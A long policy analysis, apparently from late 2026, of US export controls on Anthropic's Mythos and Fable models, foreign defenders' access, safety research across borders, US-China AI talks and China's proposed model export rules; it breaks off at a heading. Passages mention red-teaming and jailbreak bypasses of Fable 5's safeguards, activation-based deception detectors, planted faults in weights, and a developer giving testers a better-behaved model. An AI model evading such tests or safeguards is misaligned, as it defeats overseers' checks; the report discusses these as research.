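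Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, the first version, found thousands of previously unknown high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security and used in firewalls, for 27 years. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the flaw to crash it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have patched both, so a hospital whose firewall runs OpenBSD is safer once it installs the update, even if it has never used Mythos.

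Anthropic's list of discoveries doesn't show how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with equal effort. If Mythos is better than older models mainly at exploiting flaws rather than finding them, defenders without it lose less than the list suggests, while attackers who obtained it would gain a great deal.

Fixes to shared software can also endanger people who are slow to install them, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Murphy and Stone (2025) report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much weaker model than Mythos, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the public descriptions of the flaws and the history of the code. So as American companies fix more flaws with Mythos, everyone else has to update faster.

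### Who received Mythos

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each organisation. British financial institutions joined before the summer, according to The Next Web, and the UK AI Security Institute was among the first testers outside the United States.

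The larger expansion of foreign access came on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access to the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which explains why it chose large suppliers rather than individual hospitals.

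Anthropic named no countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* lists India, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and South Korea and attributes the list to an Anthropic post, but the company's announcement doesn't contain it. Australia's inclusion is better supported. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, welcomed the inclusion of the country's government and private companies. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reports that members include the South Korean companies Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom, the military alliance NATO, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, though Anthropic had not confirmed the full list.

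Ten days after this expansion, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5. The new partners had been promised Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, and it is unclear whether they kept access to it during the shutdown. An official at South Korea's science ministry said on 14 June that the ministry was establishing the facts and discussing possible responses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*.

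On 26 June, Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners, restoring access for more than 100 companies and institutions. These were American, according to the headline of The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The clearance also covered their foreign staff, so a French engineer could use Mythos 5 again at an approved American company but not at a hospital in Lyon.

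| Place | Reported access before the order | Known position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Offered to ENISA, with terms unsettled | ENISA testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, without the newer 5.1 |
| United Kingdom | UK AI Security Institute and some financial institutions | The institute also lacked 5.1 in September, according to an unnamed insider |
| Australia | Government and private companies, confirmed by the signals agency | Unclear |
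| South Korea | Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom, according to the press | Ministry assessing the effects in June, later position unclear |
| Japan and India | Unnamed organisations, according to the press | Unclear |

The position of individual countries has mattered less since 6 October, when Anthropic replaced its partner list with an application scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all including recent Mythos models. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to attacks and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Red Team Access lets specialist testers write exploits and attack systems with their owners' permission. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and those banks use to transfer money. Anthropic and the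 US government review every application for this tier together.

The scheme's published rules contain no nationality test. Applicants need an Anthropic account, so the company's exclusion of China still applies, but a security team in Osaka or Mumbai can apply on the same terms as one in Ohio. Existing Glasswing members were due to move into the top tier. If Anthropic counted ENISA as a member, the agency should by now have newer models than the one it spent all summer waiting for. The rules don't show how many foreign applicants succeed or how often American officials object.

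### Why the European agency waited until September

ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 is the best-documented foreign case, and the June order explains only part of it. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, Anthropic proposed access in late May after European lobbying. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency had the model. The order was in force for 18 of those roughly 100 days.

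Some of the delay arose in Europe. A source told Agence Europe that the priority was to set up a framework to guarantee secure access on the European side, and an ENISA spokesperson said that Anthropic had offered access but the conditions were still under discussion. The US government also still had influence after the order ended, because Anthropic continued to coordinate with it on the return of international partners. No public account shows how much of the remaining delay was due to the EU, the US government or Anthropic.

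OpenAI moved faster. By 11 May it was in talks with the Commission about a model for finding and exploiting flaws, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA received the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber and later the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. The agency had Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a competitor to Glasswing for finding flaws and generating patches.

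A second American supplier therefore gave European defenders something to use while they waited for the first. Having two suppliers protects them against delays caused by one company's caution or legal review. It protects them less against the US government, which had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month that it restricted Mythos.

### The security researchers' letter

Two days after the order, 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Nearly 150 people eventually signed it. The original signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. They demanded that the government lift the controls on Fable and Mythos and, in future, assess AI risks through an open, scientific and transparent process (Poireault,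 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*).

The signatories accepted that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. But they argued that any secure coding assistant must be able to identify insecure code, that rival models could already do so, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries advanced. James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at CEPA, a Washington think tank, goes further, writing that at least four other countries have hacking capabilities equal or close to those of the United States. If so, the order denied the most capable governments very little. But Lewis offers no measurements, and a foreign intelligence service's skill is weak evidence of what a criminal gang can do.

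The best reply to the letter is that giving the model to everyone at once could help attackers first, even if defenders outnumber them. In a hypothetical case, a company uses Mythos to find a flaw, takes 60 days to release a fix, and its customers take another 30 to install it. Attackers who get an equally good model on the same day have up to 90 days to find and use the flaw. If they get it six months later, customers have already installed the fix.

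Anthropic's figures suggest that the delay is real. By early June, after eight weeks, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, an average of more than 25 per partner per week. Anthropic says the bottleneck in security is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, not finding them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) agrees that finding flaws does not patch them. It concludes that governments should spend more on resilience and put less effort into restricting access, and notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

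This reply may be wrong about where patching is slow. Murphy and Stone cite Google's security researchers, who reported previously unknown flaws to vendors and found that the vendors fixed 96.9% of them within the deadline for publication, normally 90 days. The longer delay came from customers who did not install the fix, and writing it was rarely the problem, at least before Mythos.

The timing argument is a good reason not to release Mythos without safeguards, but nobody proposed doing that. It is a weaker reason to deny access to a vetted Australian power company, which could use the model to find flaws without revealing them to attackers. A defender of the order could answer that each new partner adds a way for access to leak, and that American authorities have less control over a partner in South Korea than over one in the United States. If true, the unconfirmed report that a China-linked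 group gained access to Mythos would support this answer. But it would also support tighter security for all partners, and the Commerce Department published nothing to suggest that foreign partners were less careful than American ones.

### Poorly resourced organisations and poorly resourced countries

Murphy and Stone explain why many defenders gain little from better AI. They contrast companies such as Google, which have skilled security teams and will pay for new defences, with "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

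Such organisations have survived mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and chose more profitable targets. AI removes much of that protection in two ways. It makes each additional attack cheaper, so a small clinic becomes worth attacking, and it shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack on those who have not fixed it.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows what the second change could mean. The malware spread through a flaw in Windows to hundreds of thousands of computers, disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. If attackers had needed only two days after that release to build the malware, even a fairly well-run hospital might not have installed the fix in time.

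AI can also help these organisations, for example by keeping an inventory of every machine and its software. The credit agency Equifax lost the records of about 148 million Americans in 2017 because its staff had overlooked one old application that needed an update. But Murphy and Stone point out that such a tool has to fit each company's mix of systems, and this work takes money and staff that these organisations by definition lack.

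Woodward and Rogoyski extend the argument to countries. In their view, an entire country is on the trailing edge if its enemies attack with frontier models that its own defenders can't use. The comparison is useful, but a clinic and a country can lag for different reasons. Murphy and Stone's clinic lags because it doesn't invest in security or install updates, and an account with Anthropic would not change that. A country may instead lag because its defenders, though excellent, have lost access to their best tool.

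A cut-off would hurt a country's strongest organisations first, because a large bank, a national security agency or a maker of medical software can put Mythos to work, whereas a small clinic probably can't. The clinic would suffer later, when its software supplier missed a flaw it would have found with Mythos. Countries that rely mostly on American software would lose less this way than countries with large software industries of their own. South Korea, with its own chipmakers and telecoms companies, has more local code to protect than a small state that buys nearly all its software from Microsoft.

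Murphy and Stone argue that firms underinvest in security partly because customers and the public bear much of the damage from a breach. A government has reason to count those losses, and unlike a company, it can pay for shared defences or require updates by law. If it does, a country without Mythos need not fall as far behind as a neglected company does.

### Evidence of harm abroad

The accounts cited here describe inconvenience from the shutdown, but none links the loss of Mythos or Fable to a successful attack or a flaw left unfixed outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the security and technology industries, and Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose work stopped mid-task. Those complaints came from customers in general, including Americans.

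This is weak evidence that there was no harm. If nobody found a flaw, there is no record that it was missed, and victims often discover intrusions late. Equifax took 76 days to notice its attackers, more than four times as long as the order lasted. One could look for harm by comparing how quickly foreign and American Glasswing partners fixed serious flaws between June and September, but most of the necessary data is available only to Anthropic and its partners.

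Indirect figures don't fill the gap. In a 2024 report, long before Mythos, IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved an average of over $2 million per breach, but organisations that buy such tools are probably better run in other ways too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested public models on a simulated company network and found that a full attempt at an attack cost about £65. That supports the fear of many more attacks, but the agency also found the models fairly easy to detect, so a hospital with ordinary monitoring has a chance of defending itself even without a frontier model.

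### Priority access and guarantees for allies

The most direct remedy is to give approved defenders abroad the same models as American defenders, which Anthropic's scheme has partly done since October. This fits the timing argument, because defenders can start work before the public gets the model. Anthropic can also keep monitoring for misuse, since members must normally let it retain their data for that purpose.

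The security conditions for access are hardest to meet for the defenders who need the most help. Even the lowest tier requires multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December it will require a form that resists fake login pages. These precautions are sensible for a dangerous tool, but if the British survey is still roughly right, most British businesses would not meet the current requirement. They are more likely to benefit through a supplier. In August Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5's defensive abilities through other security companies' products and set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). An organisation such as a clinic would receive those developers' fixes as ordinary software updates.

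Deciding who approves the defenders is a separate problem. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the access tiers. This would make the rules less dependent on a company's commercial interests. The US government could still override them, because an export order binds the developer regardless of what an institute in London decides.

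Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want allied governments to negotiate guarantees like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and a remedy if access stops. Such an agreement needs little money and might have prevented the worst of what happened in June. Its value depends on whether Washington would keep to it in a crisis. Washington's promise is more believable if it would lose something by breaking it, and some allies have that leverage. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the world's leading supplier of the lithography machines used to make chips. Guarantees can also come with conditions, as when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology.

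### Stored models and domestic computing

A country can guard against losing access by keeping the weights of a good open model on its own disks and having enough computers to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights rather than relying on a hosting service, because a government can block access to a host as easily as to an API. They also recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers and regularly practise switching to the stored model. A hospital that has never tried the switch may find during an attack that its software doesn't work with the replacement.

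The table lists their rough costs for what a state without its own frontier developer could afford, except for the last row, which gives the cost of what they consider out of reach.

| Investment | Indicative cost | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computing to run open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A fallback that no foreign government can switch off |
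| An open model adapted to national needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Better service in local languages and specialist fields |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The ability to judge models and put them to use |
| Training a frontier model | One to three billion dollars per model by late 2027 | Independence from foreign developers, until the next generation |

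The first three figures are Woodward and Rogoyski's own order-of-magnitude estimates, without separate sources. The fourth draws on published projections, including a consultancy's. Their hardware figures allow a rough check on the first figure. They put a cluster of 100,000 accelerator chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. One copy of Kimi K3, at the recommended minimum of 64 chips, would then need about $2 million to $3 million of hardware. Thirty million dollars would buy the hardware for roughly ten to fifteen copies, excluding electricity and staff.

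"Tens of millions" is therefore plausible for a service that keeps ministries and essential operators running. It may be far too little to search a whole country's software for flaws, which requires a model to read enormous amounts of code. The stored model would be weaker on the hardest tasks, as Kimi K3's test results showed, but good enough for much daily work. It is also the only one of these remedies that keeps working if every foreign supplier withdraws at once.

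### National models

Building a national frontier model is poor insurance for nearly every country. The cost recurs with each generation, and a country that falls a year behind has spent billions on a model no better than one it could have downloaded. Britain is a good test case because it has strong researchers and a government willing to spend. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

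National programmes also tend to replace one foreign dependence with another. About 70% of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The owner of a model trained in Abu Dhabi on American chips controls the finished weights, but the American government still influences whether the owner can train a successor. Adapting an open model costs about a thousandth as much as training a new one, but making it fluent in Hindi or Japanese does little for cyber defence, because it barely helps the model find flaws in code.

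Woodward and Rogoyski think a country short of money would almost certainly get more protection today from improving basic security than from training a model. The attacks they review exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Fixing these does not require the US government's permission, and it also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

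## Safety research across borders

Researchers who study how frontier models fail can't do that work without access to one. Some look for jailbreaks, while others measure how much a model could help a criminal or try to tell when it is deceiving its users. Developers use the findings to raise B, the share of harmful attempts that their safeguards block. Researchers who had deep access to a model lose the most from a country-based restriction, but few people outside the developer ever have such access.

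### Four levels of access

Researchers with an ordinary account can search for jailbreaks or check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Hindi as reliably as in English. Measuring the most a model can do requires more access, because when a model refuses a task, testers can't see how well it could have done it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when they compared those models with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

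Other work needs activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer. Researchers can compare activations from honest answers with those from answers the model was told to falsify, and train a detector that might catch deception the text doesn't reveal. They can also retrain the model if they have its weights, for example to plant a fault and see whether ordinary safety training removes it.

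| Access | Example of safety research | Who usually has it for a closed model | Who loses it under a rule like the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Searching for jailbreaks | Any customer in a permitted country | All foreign researchers |
| Use without filters | Measuring hacking ability | Developer's staff, government testers, some approved partners | Foreign testers and partners |
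| Activations | Detecting deception | Developer's staff | Foreign staff |
| Weights | Testing whether safety training removes a planted fault | Developer's staff | Foreign staff |

Most foreign academics therefore had only ordinary user access to lose. Losing it still matters, because people who try different things find different jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a narrow way around them. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study such techniques, but it can't learn this way from people who can't use the model.

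Many researchers in China use American models through overseas proxies, as MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. This works poorly for safety research, because a test is worthless if the reseller has secretly swapped in another model.

### Research on open-weight models

Open weights give researchers every kind of access in the table. A doctoral student in Nairobi who runs a version of Alibaba's Qwen on university computers can read its activations and retrain it, which no ordinary customer can do with Fable 5. Much academic work on activations already uses open models for this reason, so restricting closed models leaves it largely unaffected. The work might even speed up if more researchers moved to open models after a restriction. It would also cover models that many companies now use and that are weak at refusing harmful requests.

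Open models can't replace closed ones in all safety research. Account checks, filters and monitoring are part of a developer's service, so only tests on that service show whether they work. New dangerous abilities have also tended to appear in closed models first. If open models follow four to seven months later, as UK AISI estimates, outside researchers who rely on them start on a problem after attackers have had months to try the closed model. Running Kimi K3, a large open model, also requires hardware worth millions of dollars, so most university groups study smaller models, which may fail in different ways.

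Even government testers can be limited when they lack a model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and the way it was hosted restricted them to selected tests. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. A laboratory with the weights and enough chips can extend such work without asking the developer.

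### Foreign staff at American laboratories

Anthropic's own staff had the deepest access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the June order covered those who were foreign nationals. For Mythos 5, the restriction lasted two weeks, until Commerce exempted these staff on 26 June. In its statement on the order, Anthropic did not say how many staff were affected or how many of them worked on safety.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, but they cite no source. They cite the think tank MacroPolo for a related figure, that over two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers trained in other countries. The second figure is better supported, but it describes elite researchers across the country, not the staff of any one company.

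Neither figure is enough to support Graylin and Rosenwasser's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. Many people born or trained abroad have become US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. In a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, 700 might be born abroad, and 300 of those might have a US passport or a green card. The order would bar the other 400, or 40% of the staff. A much smaller share could still stall a team if it included the person who built a particular safeguard.

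The order came at an awkward time for safety work, because Anthropic spent part of June training the classifier that blocks the technique Amazon had reported. The order did not name the classifier, so foreign engineers could presumably work on it, but under the order's wording they could not test it on Fable 5, the model it was meant to protect.

The same rule could affect safety teams at other organisations, and Greenberg Traurig warns that it can extend to indirect use. An American university whose research group shares one account would have to work out which students may use it. The exemption for fundamental research covers results that scientists intend to publish, but not the controlled technology they need to get those results.

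Checking staff carefully is reasonable, because an employee who can copy the weights could do more damage than almost any customer, and a foreign government may be able to threaten an employee's relatives at home. But citizenship is a crude way to identify risky employees. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after 14 days, which suggests it did not see them as the main danger.

### Government testers and the June order

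Governments began to organise joint testing before the current restrictions. In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes and similar offices. The United States did not invite China, as Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes. In the network's first joint exercise, several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their methods. The model's weights were public, so they did not need Meta's permission.

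Testing a closed model requires an agreement with the developer. The British and American institutes first tested an Anthropic model together before its release in autumn 2024, and both later took part in the attacks on Fable 5's safeguards.

The June order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, and no exception for allied governments has been made public. As worded, it ended British testers' access to a model whose safeguards they had helped examine a few weeks earlier. It is not publicly known whether Commerce gave them a licence or they had to wait. The partnership survived, since the two institutes published their test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about three weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. That test included unfiltered American models, but the assessment does not specify which institute ran them or when.

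A foreign tester would have been especially useful in June, because the dispute was about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, and the American testing body, CAISI, belongs to the department that issued the order. UK AISI knew the same safeguards and had no direct part in the dispute. If UK AISI did lose access, the order shut out one of the few outside bodies that could have checked the government's reasons for issuing it.

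### Sanctions rules at NeurIPS

Researchers also depend on conferences, where they publish their work and review one another's. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest in AI. In March 2026 its organisers, a foundation based in California, announced they would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected.

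The rule excluded researchers based on their employer, not their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at an unsanctioned university could still submit a paper. But the sanctions database the rule relied on lists dozens of Chinese organisations, including large telecoms firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

NeurIPS backed down after four days. It apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required. The corrected policy refers only to a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and NeurIPS said this matches the rules of other large computing conferences.

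By then Chinese institutions had responded with a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Chinese professional bodies withdrew funding from scientists who wanted to attend. Some scientists turned down invitations to help run peer review, and Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned.

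The Wire China found in April that the fallout had continued after the correction. The American rule that provoked the dispute was in force for less than a week and may not have kept out any papers. After that, pressure from their own institutions kept Chinese scientists away. It is unclear how many will be absent when the conference meets in Sydney this December, or how many of them work on safety.

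### Evidence from medical research

No one seems to have measured how much American restrictions have reduced joint work on AI safety. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, began investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties, mostly with China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses publication records from 2010 to 2021 to follow more than 113,000 scientists working in the United States.

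One study compared scientists who had previously published with colleagues in China to those who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH began its investigations, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others, especially when the study accounted for the influence of their papers. The decline was steeper in fields with more NIH money and more collaboration with China. The NIH investigated only a few hundred people, so most of the scientists in the study were never under suspicion. In interviews, some said they had become reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese colleagues.

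The comparison is sensible because both kinds of scientist worked across borders, but it can't fully separate the effect of the investigations from everything else that affected work with China in those years, above all the pandemic. The June order also affected researchers differently. The scientists in the earlier period kept their laboratories and instruments but feared for their grants and careers, whereas a researcher without Fable 5 has lost a tool but risks nothing by talking to a foreign colleague.

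The study is therefore more relevant to the NeurIPS dispute and the foreign-staff clause than to ordinary blocks on access. It gives some reason to expect that a rule aimed at a few people will discourage many others, and that this effect will outlast the rule. It doesn't help estimate the size of the effect in AI, where many safety researchers work for companies and don't depend on government grants.

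### Talks between the United States and China

Until 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the American side wanted to discuss misuse, including misuse by China, while the Chinese side mostly criticised American restrictions. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent diplomats and policy generalists who did not engage with the risks of frontier models.

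Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos gave Washington a reason to seek cooperation with China again. If the United States restricts access to its most dangerous models and China does not, criminals and terrorists can get the same abilities from Chinese models. On this view, restricting access makes cooperation more necessary, because the restriction can't work for long without it.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. The June order does not seem to have stopped the talks. The first session took place in New York in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The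 two sides did not discuss chip export controls in the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said in November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent expected another round of talks in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

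Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

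So far the two governments have promised to warn each other, which doesn't require either to share models or research methods. That may be why they could agree to this while the restrictions were growing. The warnings would be useful in an emergency but would do little for research.

Unofficial talks have gone deeper. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of "track two" dialogues, in which experts from both countries meet at think tanks and universities. R. David Edelman has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years (Hass and Edelman, *From Geneva*, 2026). In the Geopolitechs article, a participant in some of these meetings found that the two sides mean different things by AI safety. The Americans worried mainly about catastrophes and loss of control over future systems, while the Chinese participants were more concerned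 with existing problems such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright.

### Which safety topics rivals can share

Joint safety research can also make a rival's models more capable. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback to make models do what people want, and it then became a large part of what made chatbots commercially useful. A good test of hacking ability contains tasks that a developer could use for training. Attackers can also use a list of jailbreaks as instructions until developers fix the flaws.

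Some Chinese experts similarly worry that joint evaluations would let American intelligence agencies collect information on Chinese companies, according to Geopolitechs. They have some grounds for this, since former US officials have recommended safety talks partly for the insight they would give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

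The risk of cooperating with a rival on AI safety research depends on the topic. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues ask whether working together on a topic would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They see promise in shared protocols and in ways to verify what a developer is doing with AI. American experts cited by Geopolitechs suggest cooperating on testing, standards and principles for reducing risk. They suggest starting with biosecurity assessments, limits on what AI agents may do without permission, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

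Red-teaming and biosecurity research seem less safe to share than the rest of that list, because their most interesting results are themselves dangerous. Two institutes could still share how they build and score a test, and whether a model passed, while withholding working exploits and details of pathogens. Sharing methods this way helps a rival judge its own models but adds little to what those models can do.

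MacCarthy goes further, proposing that a neutral body set standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against them, including open-weight Chinese models, and American hosting companies would have to check that foreign open models had passed before offering them. A model's test results would matter more than its country of origin, although nobody could enforce the rules on copies that people had already downloaded.

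Agreeing on how deep the tests should go would be harder. A thorough check of a closed model requires its weights or at least its activations, and Geopolitechs expects China to consider any such demand unacceptable. American companies would presumably refuse Chinese inspectors too. Testing through an ordinary account is easier to accept but proves less, since a developer could give the testers a better-behaved version than the one it uses itself. Open-weight models avoid this problem. American researchers can inspect Qwen's weights without Beijing's permission, but Chinese researchers can't inspect Fable 5's.

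## Chinese and American moves in 2026 to restrict Chinese models

American researchers can inspect Qwen, and a British hospital can keep Kimi K3 as a fallback, only because Chinese developers have published their weights. During 2026, officials in Beijing discussed whether to limit foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, while officials and members of Congress in Washington discussed whether Americans should use Chinese models at all.

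### The July talks in Beijing

In early July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the Reuters story as published in The Straits Times, reports that the talks covered closed and open models, including some that the companies had not yet released. One source said officials also considered treating any leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. All three sources were anonymous and did not know when or whether any limits would take effect.

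More important for safety, the Financial Times soon reported that the ministry was considering limits on foreign downloads of model weights but would still let overseas customers use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

The idea of restricting Chinese models predates the American order in June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the talks look like retaliation because they overlapped with it. In April, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that developed its AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system that would keep the most sensitive models inside the country. Chinese officials also feared that Washington would use Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. They therefore had reasons other than retaliation, though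 the American order may have sped up the talks.

On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI, which some observers took as a promise that Chinese models would remain available to download. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

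### The October proposal

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a proposal to control exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The list includes large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). Under the proposal, companies could not export banned technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones.

A large model would be restricted if it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The Biden administration used the same computation threshold in its abandoned rule on model weights. The ranking condition is unusual because a model could stop meeting it once others overtook it. A model of any size would also be restricted if its developer trained it on what China classes as "important data", and banned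 from export if the developer used "core data".

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) identifies which existing models meet the proposal's criteria. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 qualify because they have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. However, the proposal exempts technology that is already public, so it would apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not to the open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek.

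Future open releases would need a licence, which the ministry would grant automatically, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson said companies could in effect export as soon as they filed. The October text is therefore much milder than the July reports suggested. Lawyers who joined the consultations said the text reflected many of the companies' requests.

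The list would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry cited the danger to critical infrastructure as a reason, much as American officials had in June. A foreign security company might therefore need permission to license a Chinese flaw-finding tool.

### Registration, and what DeepSeek and MiniMax did

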